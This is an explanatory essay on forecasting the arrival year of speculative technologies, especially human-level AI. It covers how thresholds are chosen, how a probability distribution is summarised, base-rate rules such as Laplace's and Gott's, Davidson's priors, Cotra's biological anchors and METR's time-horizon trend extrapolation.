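# Choosing a date for a speculative technology: when a later guess is as defensible as an earlier one

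## What does it mean to name a date?

A date forecast is a claim about the year in which a specified technological event will happen. Engineers, investors, officials and journalists make such claims about fusion power, driverless cars and human-level artificial intelligence, often on evidence too thin to fix a year. One of the best known comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who used the word "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came "before 2005 or after 2030".

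That is a window of twenty-five years. Vinge explained that he gave it in calendar years because Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for three decades. Anyone can repeat "thirty years from now" indefinitely without being wrong, but a prediction that names 2030 can be checked when that year comes. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a later printing of the essay, kept the window and added a 2003 note in which he wrote that he still thought it reasonable.

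The 1993 text contains other dates, though. In the abstract, Vinge put "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, which gives 2023. Further on, he wished he could view these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty, which gives about 2013. Some later readers have kept only the thirty years. Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge*, an anonymous entry in an online archive of AI predictions, marks the forecast closed and incorrect as of 2023. The essay Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* likewise treats the date as a few years past. Both leave out the range, running to 2030, that Vinge offered as his more specific statement. Even the range is incomplete as a forecast, because he attached no probability to "surprised", and people can be surprised by things to which they gave one chance in five or one in fifty.

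### What has to happen by then

A forecast year means little until the forecaster has stated the threshold, which is what must have happened for the forecast to count as fulfilled. Vinge's threshold was the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, and he allowed four routes to it: a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, a large network that wakes up together with its users, an interface so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and a biological improvement of the human brain. Because any one of them would count, his date should fall earlier than a date for thinking computers alone. In his abstract he sets a still lower threshold, predicting only that we will have the means to create superhuman intelligence.

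The names of older technologies are ambiguous in the same way. "Fusion power" might mean a laboratory reaction that releases more energy than it absorbs, or a plant that sells electricity at a price people will pay. A "driverless car" might be one that carries passengers around a single well-mapped district, or one that goes anywhere in any weather. Two people who agree about all the engineering can still name years far apart if they mean different things by the term.

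The choice of threshold alone moved Daniel Kokotajlo's date by about a year and Eli Lifland's by about three. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI employee. The group forecasts two thresholds separately. The first is an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The second is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had previously thought the first was as likely as not by late 2029, and Lifland by early 2032. For the second, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their January 2026 dates as December 2030 and January 2035.

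Some thresholds are vague. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning their route from the valley know what it means to be inside the cloud, but as they climb through thickening haze they cannot say at which step they entered it. Ord concludes that vague thresholds are useful from a distance and much less so close up, and he notes that a piece in *Nature* had already argued in February 2026 that existing systems qualify as AGI. He instead forecasts "transformative AI", which he describes loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. That threshold is closer to what a planner cares about, but it is also vague, because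 the two halves of the description could come true years apart.

A date can also depend on an unstated condition. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third forecaster conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they had not made clear whether their years were for the world as it will actually go or for one in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it. Their supplementary materials had implied the first, while some of them had explicitly assumed the second. They have since settled on the second, so if governments do intervene, a missed date would not count against their forecast.

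### One belief, several dates

Suppose that forecasters agree on the threshold and on every condition. A single year can still mean several things, because a careful forecaster does not believe in a single year. What the forecaster has is a probability distribution over dates, that is, chances spread over all the years in which the event might happen. Several numbers can summarise such a spread:

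- The mode is the single most likely year.
- The median date is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.
- The mean is the average of all the possible dates, each weighted by its chance.
- The 80% interval runs from the year with a 10% chance of earlier arrival to the year with a 90% chance.

The mode, median and mean coincide on a symmetrical bell curve, but waiting times are rarely distributed symmetrically. The event cannot happen in the past, but it can be delayed for a very long time, so the curve rises quickly and then trails off to the right. In a right-skewed distribution like this, the mode usually comes before the median, and the median before the mean.

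The lognormal distribution is a convenient example. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so waiting less than half the median time is exactly as likely as waiting more than twice the median time. The curve is determined by its median m and its spread σ (sigma), which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The mode is m × e^(−σ²) and the mean is m × e^(σ²/2). With a median of 12 years and a sigma of 1, the mode is about 4.4 years, the mean is about 19.8 years, and the 80% interval runs from about 3.3 to 43 years.

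Someone who held this belief in October 2026 could honestly answer "early 2031", "late 2038" or "the middle of 2046", which are the mode, median and mean of the same probability curve. The chance that the event has happened is 16% by the mode, 50% by the median and 69% by the mean. Even the twelve months around the mode, where the curve peaks, hold only about 5% of the probability.

The gap between the dates comes from the spread, as the same calculation shows when the median stays at 12 years and sigma changes.

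| Sigma | Mode (years) | Median (years) | Mean (years) | 80% interval (years) | Chance of arrival by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 12 | 13.6 | 6.3 to 23 | 31% |
| 1.0 | 4.4 | 12 | 19.8 | 3.3 to 43 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 12 | 37.0 | 1.8 to 82 | 7% |

If forecasters become less certain but keep the same median, their most likely year moves earlier and their mean moves later. In the last row, the most likely year falls before the 80% interval begins. An early "most likely year" can therefore reflect uncertainty as easily as confidence, and someone who hears only the year cannot tell which.

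The mean is also finite only if the event is certain to happen eventually. Even a 1% chance of "never" makes the average waiting time infinite, while the median barely moves. Vinge allowed that the Singularity might not happen at all, a possibility that is left out when a forecast gives only a year. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, considered whether it would happen separately from when. He multiplied three chances: that human-level AI arrives within a century, that it then rapidly improves itself, and that the improvement transforms the world beyond recognition. He thought a reasonable person could put each of the first two anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and the third from 0.2 to 0.9, which gives a product between 0.2% and just over 70%.

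In ordinary speech, people also name a year for reasons other than summarizing a distribution. The year may be a deadline, after which the speaker would admit to having been wrong, the earliest date the speaker won't rule out, or an illustration chosen to make a story concrete. The wording sometimes shows which is meant. Ord's Forethought essay quotes two statements that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a month apart in early 2025. In January, Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to come in 2026–2027, which sounds like a mode. In February, he wrote that AI amounting to a country of geniuses would come "possibly" by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030. This second wording makes 2026 and 2027 sound like early possibilities and 2030 sound close to a deadline.

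### The year 2027 and the curve behind it

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They called it their best guess and also one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. Scott Alexander explained at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would be annoying. Alexander, whose own median was later, suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". In November 2025 the group added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Even so, Eli Lifland remarked in a summer 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that one could debate whether "most likely" had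 meant the median or the mode.

Much of the press and some critics took the year in *AI 2027* for a deadline. When Kokotajlo said in late 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in the story, the AI critic Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated this as taking back a promise. In January 2026, TechCentral.ie ran the headline *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI*. The AI Futures Project replied that several newspapers had compared its old mode (the most likely year) with a new date based on medians, and had also mistaken Lifland's settings in the group's computer model for Kokotajlo's views. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months, but the papers measured the delay from the wrong starting point. The authors bear some of the blame, as they partly admit, because they put a year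 on the cover and their medians where few would look.

Kokotajlo has published a full probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Ord's Forethought essay uses it to argue against naming any single year. The most likely year is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. These figures date from early 2026. That April, the AI Futures Project moved its medians for this threshold about a year and a half sooner, and Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* covers a later update towards shorter timelines. The shape of the distribution matters more here than the years, and Ord finds much the same shape in the distributions of forecasters who expect AI decades later.

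Ord asks which number sums up Kokotajlo's forecast. The peak is the curve's only visible feature, but Kokotajlo thinks the event will probably not have happened by then. The median is at an unremarkable point on the slope. If the forecaster says "four years", nearly everyone will hear something like three to five, when the forecaster means a 10% chance of one year or less and a 10% chance of more than twenty-five. Most people, Ord writes, take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened, rather than as the median, as academics may hope. When the year passes without the event, which is more likely than not on Kokotajlo's own figures, the public writes off the forecaster and perhaps the whole field.

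Ord also suspects that naming single years makes people seem to disagree when they don't. One person might say that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true on Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

Ord's argument about communication is persuasive, but he overstates a little how uninformative the forecast is. He imagines a policymaker who understands the curve and says that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord calls this a pretty good summary while granting that it undersells the information, but it undersells it by a lot. Ord's own breakdown of the curve puts 28% on the current US presidential term and 35% on the next, so Kokotajlo thinks it nearly two to one that the event comes before early 2033. Many people would dispute that, so the forecast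 makes a substantive claim. Single numbers are also useful for seeing whether a forecaster's view has changed, which requires the same statistic for the same threshold at two times. The AI Futures Project tracks medians because it has the most past data on them. But a single year doesn't show readers how uncertain the forecaster is. A median with an 80% interval conveys most of that information in three numbers.

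Whether anyone should trust those numbers depends on calibration, which is how closely stated chances match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. People are often overconfident. Nielsen cites a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were 100% certain of spelling a word correctly got it right only 80% of the time. If a forecaster's 80% intervals for dates are well calibrated, then over many forecasts about eight events in ten fall inside them, with roughly one in ten arriving early and one in ten late. Intervals that are too wide are also poorly calibrated, because nearly every event falls inside them. A single forecast hardly tests calibration at all. If 2028 ends without the AI that Kokotajlo describes, he gave that outcome a 73% chance, and arrival in 2045 would still fall within his interval.

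## How can a date be set with almost no evidence?

A forecaster who knows only how long people have been trying to build something, and that they have not yet succeeded, can still work out a probability distribution over dates. AI is a convenient example because most people date the field from 1956, when researchers met at Dartmouth College. By October 2026, people had been trying for 70 years without producing human-level AI, leaving aside the claim that existing systems already qualify.

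### Laplace's rule of succession

In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and he began by assuming that every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, was equally likely.

Let p be the chance that a technology succeeds in any one year. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. The chance of n + 1 failures in a row likewise averages 1/(n + 2). After n years of failure, the chance that the next year also fails is the second average divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance of success that year is 1/(n + 2). Multiplying the yearly chances of failure over the next m years gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) as the chance of no success in that time.

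After 70 years of failure, the chance that human-level AI arrives in the coming year is 1 in 72. The chance within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%, and the median wait is 71 years. Each further year of failure is evidence that the yearly chance of success is low, so the estimate of that chance falls and the median date moves later.

The rule's answer depends on how long a trial is, which Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate with earthquakes in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. Suppose a region has gone ten years without an earthquake. A seismologist who counts the decade as one trial gets a two-thirds chance of another decade without one, while a seismologist who counts ten yearly trials gets 11/21. They disagree because "every chance is equally likely" is a different assumption for a decade than for a year. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the unit: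 after T years without the event, the chance of t more years without it is 1/(1 + t/T). For AI, the choice of unit now makes little difference. The chance that it arrives within the next ten years is 11% with decade-long trials, 12.3% with yearly ones and 12.5% with the corrected formula.

### Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had reached the same formula with a different argument. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit. It was equally likely to fall at any point in the Wall's existence, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half. In that case the Wall would last between a third and three times as long as it already had, or another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later. Gott published the argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle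 for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that observers should not assume they occupy a special place.

Suppose that something has lasted T years. If it lasts exactly x more, then T/(T + x) of its life has passed. Gott takes the share that has passed to be equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than x only if that share is smaller than T/(T + x), so:

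P(wait longer than x) = T/(T + x)

For AI research, T is 70 years, so the median wait is another 70 years, which gives 2096. There is a 10% chance of arrival within about 8 years and a 10% chance of a wait longer than 630 years. The most likely single year is always the coming one, and the mean wait is infinite, so the forecast's mode, median and mean differ widely.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains why a long wait so far can imply a long wait to come, without any assumption about special moments. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. Ord analyses it through the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next year given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose a technology's hazard rate is constant but unknown, and every value from zero up to some maximum is equally likely. After many years without the event, high rates look implausible,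 because they would probably have produced it by now. Averaging over the rates that are still plausible, Ord finds that the median remaining wait approaches the time already elapsed. The estimate grows because the forecaster has learned that the problem was probably hard all along, and the problem itself need not be getting harder.

Ord shows that the effect weakens when the hazard rate is rising. If the hazard rate grows in proportion to the time spent, his formula implies a median wait of about 0.41 × T, or 29 years for AI. If it grows exponentially, the effect disappears.

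Gott's rule has passed some tests. Ord reports that of the 44 Broadway plays running on the day the *Nature* paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the 95% intervals that Gott's method assigned. Gott also checked 313 world leaders in office that day and found that 94.55% left power within their intervals, assuming that none still in office would serve past the age of 100.

These results are less impressive than they look, because a 95% interval on Gott's rule runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For AI research, that means a wait of 1.8 to 2,730 years. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objects that anyone could write down such a wide range without any analysis, and that the rule should be judged on the high chances it gives to very long futures. The rule gives a woman on her 50th birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three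 chance of living past 150.

Caves traces the mistake to how the rule uses the present age. Someone who comes across the Wall without knowing when it was built can reasonably treat the moment of their visit as random. Someone who knows it is eight years old should start from what they already believed about how long such walls last and rule out every duration under eight years. That gives Gott's figures only if they know of no typical time scale, and people do know the typical length of a human life. Ord's analysis explains how the rule can pass its tests anyway. If someone guessed, in every year of everyone's life, that the person would live as long again, the guesses would be too high exactly as often as too low. They would be calibrated in that sense but badly wrong for most infants and most old people.

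### Counting effort instead of years

Ord points out that reasoning similar to Gott's can apply directly to quantities other than time, such as an album's sales, since a buyer might reasonably expect to come anywhere in the order of all the people who will ever buy it. For a technology, the natural alternative to time is the total work people have put into it.

If we measure time by effort, there is an even chance that success will take at least as much further effort as people have already spent. If cumulative effort doubles every five years, people will spend that much again in the next five, so the median wait is five years instead of 70. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes a similar argument about the number of people interested in AI. If that number grows exponentially, a randomly chosen person from the group should expect to be living about one doubling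 before the end.

With steady doubling every d years, the chance of waiting longer than x years is 2^(−x/d). This means the hazard rate is constant, at about 13% a year when d is five, compared with 1.4% for the coming year on the calendar clock. The Lindy effect disappears, as Ord's result for exponentially growing hazards implies. The table applies Gott's rule in October 2026 with four clocks.

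| Clock | 10% chance by | Median date | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 1956 | 2034 | 2096 | 2656 |
| Years since 2000 | 2029 | 2052 | 2260 |
| Effort, doubling every 5 years | 2027 | 2031 | 2043 |
| Effort, doubling every 20 years | 2029 | 2046 | 2093 |

The median dates differ by up to 65 years, even though every row uses the same rule and the same evidence, which is only that attempts have failed so far. The doubling time is itself uncertain. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) found sources suggesting that the number of AI researchers had been growing by anything from 3% to 21% a year. At the lowest rate the number doubles in 23 years, and at the highest in just under four. The short dates also assume that the growth continues. If yearly effort had been doubling every five years and then stayed at its present level, cumulative effort would take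 about seven years to double and about 65 to grow tenfold.

The estimate also depends on how we count effort. The five-year median counts a researcher-year in 2026 the same as one in 1960. If ideas get harder to find as a field matures, it may be better to count each doubling of total effort equally. Total effort that doubles every five years doubles 14 times in 70 years, so Gott's rule then gives a median wait of 14 more doublings, or another 70 years at the same rate.

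### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is the fullest careful attempt at this kind of forecasting for AI. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only two things each year: how much people are putting into AI research, and that nobody has built AGI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The report estimates the probability that this person, at the end of 2020, should give to AGI being built by 2036.

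Davidson starts with Laplace's rule. After 64 years without success, it gives a 20% chance of AGI in the next 16. But in 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. Because the rule's initial estimate is so high, its estimate 64 years later is still too high.

Davidson therefore replaces the 50% in Laplace's rule with a lower "first-trial probability", the chance that the first year of work succeeds. If this is 1/N, then on his usual settings the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. When N is large, past failures have little effect on the estimate. His example is a traveller in an unfamiliar country who sees ten dry days in a row. If the traveller began by expecting rain on half of all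 days, the estimate should drop from 1/2 to 1/12. If the traveller began with 1 in 50, it should drop only to 1 in 60. Another setting controls how fast failures lower the estimate, but changing it within the range he thinks reasonable makes little difference.

Davidson takes N from four reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate.

He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he lowers his estimate to a 25% chance of success in a century of work, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. A more optimistic reading gives 1/50.

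The second class consists of high-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. Davidson supposes there are ten of them and expects fewer than one in twenty to arrive within a decade, which puts the figure below 1/100. The third class is technologies that transformed work and society. If there have been two of these, and they become more likely as technology advances faster, the figure should be below about 1/130. The last class is notable mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Davidson thinks this class has the best data of the four but is the least relevant.

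He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. If the count starts in 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.5% at the low end, 4.2% in the middle and 8.9% at the high end.

Davidson then changes what counts as a trial. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same answer as when trials are measured in calendar time. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so each year contains more trials. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This version has even more trials per year, because computation was getting cheaper and Davidson expected spending on the largest systems to reach between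 $100 million and $100 billion by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Finally, he combines the versions. He gives each a starting weight, then lowers the weight of those that would have made AGI likely by 2020, because it didn't arrive. He also assigns about a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. The central result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. The median date on the central estimate is therefore after 2100.

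That is far from the five-year median on the simple effort clock, mostly because of two choices. Davidson counts percentage increases in effort rather than weighting every researcher-year equally, as the simple clock does, and he starts from a much lower chance of success. When he keeps Laplace's 50% starting chance and treats each researcher-year as a trial, he gets a 71% chance of success by 2036.

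### Objections to the method

The starting year looks arbitrary. Davidson considers 1945, when the first digital computer appeared; 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable; and 5000 BC, on the view that people have always wanted to automate their work. The choice matters a lot under Laplace's rule, where moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 43%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same move raises it only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.2% if every year counts equally, but it rises to about 3% when Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress.

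This answers the objection, because the years of failure no longer affect the result, so the starting year doesn't either. But the result then depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, which Davidson chose by judgement.

He says he picked the four reference classes because he could get numbers out of them, calls every one of the arguments fairly weak, and accepts that others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the report, goes further and calls the method "useless", partly because no clear event counts as the "first trial". The first-trial objection is the easier one to answer. A forecaster can start with a judgement about a longer period, such as a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years, and work backwards to whatever trial length is convenient.

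The hand-picked classes are a more serious problem, but they don't leave the answer completely open. On the calendar clock, even a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives only a 12% chance by 2036, because 64 years of failure sharply lower a high starting estimate. There is no matching limit at the low end, where 1/3000 gives about 0.5%. Davidson concludes that a sceptic who puts the chance by 2036 well below 5% must be relying on a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would probably take centuries, because decades of failure can't justify so low a figure.

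*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* also criticizes these models for keeping the yearly chance of success fixed, when it presumably rises as technology improves. Davidson tested versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order, which makes early success nearly impossible. After about 50 years of effort, the results of these versions were within a factor of two of those from his simple model. They agree only because the multi-step versions contain no information about how many steps remain, which many people consider the most important thing to know about AI.

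Davidson deliberately left such information out to get a starting point that other evidence could adjust. The omission can distort the answer in either direction. In 2021 he thought his near-term probabilities were too high because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Ruling out arrival by 2025 lowers his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. That calculation uses forecasts of researchers and computation but otherwise ignores how much AI improved in the meantime.

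He accepts that the framework is of little use where better evidence exists. Nobody needs a base rate for the release of the next iPhone once the date has been announced. There is also little need for one when progress towards the threshold can be measured. For example, the number of transistors on a chip rose steadily enough for people to extend the trend and estimate the year it would reach a given level.

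## How does a trend produce a date?

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, saw that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He extended the trend ten years and forecast 65,000 components by 1975. The same method produces a date if the forecaster instead chooses a threshold and works out when the trend will reach it. That date depends on four choices: the quantity to measure, its growth rate, the shape of the curve, and the threshold.

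If a quantity stands at y today and doubles every d months, it will stand at y × 2^(t/d) after t months. Setting that equal to the threshold and solving for t gives:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. A chip with a billion transistors is about ten doublings away from a trillion, so at one doubling every two years the wait is about 20 years. If the true threshold is twice as high as the forecaster thought, the date slips by one doubling time, which is two years here, but if the true doubling time is twice as long, the whole wait doubles to about 40 years.

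### Extrapolating a cost

The best evidence that extrapolating a trend works comes from technology costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested the method on the historical costs of 53 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and electronics. For each past year, they estimated the rate of decline using only the five years before it, then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They compared more than 6,000 of these forecasts with the actual costs.

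Farmer and Lafond's model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it falls by an average amount plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. Forecast errors grow with the horizon because the shocks accumulate and any mistake in the estimated average is repeated every year. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, made from m years of data, is proportional to τ + τ²/m. With five years of data, the typical error is about three times the size of one yearly shock at a horizon of five years, and ten times at 20 years. Farmer and Lafond found that real errors grew much as the model predicts, once they allowed for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years.

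Errors in forecasting a cost cause errors in forecasting a date. Suppose a cost falls by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%, and a forecaster has 30 years of data. By the simple formula, the forecast date for reaching a cost target has a standard error of about five and a half years if the target is ten years away, and nearly nine years if it is 20 years away. A forecaster who gives only the central year omits the tested estimate of error, which is most of what the method offers.

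Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies whose costs showed no clear improvement, so their result applies to series that already have a trend. A cost forecast also has the advantage that the threshold is usually known. For example, a company planning to sell solar power can look up the price of electricity from coal.

### Computing power and the brain

People who wanted a date for human-level AI had a good trend in the price of computing, but they didn't know how much computing would be enough. Several of them based their estimates of that amount on biology.

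In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs roughly 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to match it by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. He explained a later version of this estimate in a 1998 paper. The retina detects edges and motion, and a robot vision program doing similar work at similar speed would need about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He then extended the trend in computer prices and concluded that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

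Computer hardware improved as fast as Moravec's trend predicted. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 2008, well beyond either of his figures. But human-level AI still did not exist, so passing his threshold was not sufficient to produce it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same approach in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2020. He allowed more time for software and chose 2029 as the date for a machine that could pass as human in conversation. He dated the Singularity to 2045. By his projections, the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

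In her 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a mind with the algorithms of 2020, rather than the computation needed to run one. She then used trends in hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and spending to project when someone would be able and willing to pay for that training.

Cotra's threshold was a weighted mixture of six anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was all the computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. A third anchor used the amount of information in the human genome. The other three, which together got 65% of the weight, estimated the computation needed to train a neural network about as demanding to run as a brain, based on experience with smaller networks.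 They differed in how long the network runs before it gets feedback on its performance. She reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough.

The mixture gave a median of about 2050. The lowest and highest anchors are 17 powers of ten apart, or about 56 doublings. Even if the computation available to a large project doubled every year, choosing one of these anchors over the other would move the date by more than half a century.

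In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Progress had been faster than she expected, but she had also lowered her threshold to AI that could automate AI research. She thought it more plausible that training with quick feedback would be enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, had attacked the method in a December 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that a brain and an AI use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. An AI's needs depend on its algorithms, he said, and nobody had yet found the ones that matter. Cotra's model allowed for better algorithms by halving the training requirement every two or three years. Yudkowsky answered that a smooth rate of improvement on known methods can't account for the discovery of a new one, and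 he thought her median was too late.

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the anchors more for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. If computation on the scale of these anchors becomes affordable within decades, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is centuries away. That defence seems right for the modest aim of bounding the date, but it gives up the central year. Yudkowsky's objection applies most strongly to anyone who quotes 2050, or 2040, as though the trend in computing had produced it.

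### Extrapolating an ability

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, found a way to extrapolate AI's abilities rather than its hardware. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and found where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model may finish in minutes.

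The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) published new estimates in January, based on 228 tasks instead of 170. They put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just over three and a half hours for GPT-5 and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimated doubling time was 196 days over the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

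The horizon then reached 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. That figure is a lower bound, because the model had come close to the limit of METR's tasks. The table applies the formula starting from 16 hours in every row but the last, which starts from a newer figure explained below. The dates come from this calculation and are not forecasts by METR.

| Doubling time | Start | 167 hours (a work month) | 2,000 hours (a work year) | 200,000 hours (a century of work) |
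|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 16 hours, March 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 | July 2029 |
| 4 months | 16 hours, March 2026 | May 2027 | July 2028 | September 2030 |
| 7 months | 16 hours, March 2026 | March 2028 | April 2030 | February 2034 |
| 3.6 months | 40 hours, September 2026 | April 2027 | May 2028 | May 2030 |

The dates run from January 2027 to February 2034, and all but the last row start from the same measurement. The choice of growth rate matters more for longer targets, shifting the date by 14 months for a work month and by four and a half years for a century of work. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours instead of 16, every date in the first three rows moves earlier by one doubling time.

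The newer figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), for which METR added much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks about a work week long, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The last row counts a work week as 40 hours and dates that horizon to Astra's release in September. It differs from the four-month row by at most four months.

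Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes one such extrapolation that she put on record in advance. In January, she extended the long-run trend from Opus 4.5 and got somewhat under 20 hours for the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. By March, she thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed over 100. A work week (40 hours) in November is at the top of her January range. The long-run trend had the right direction but was too slow.

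### What the horizon leaves uncertain

The measured level is noisy. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the interval was this wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to mark its upper limit. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite and estimated the rest.

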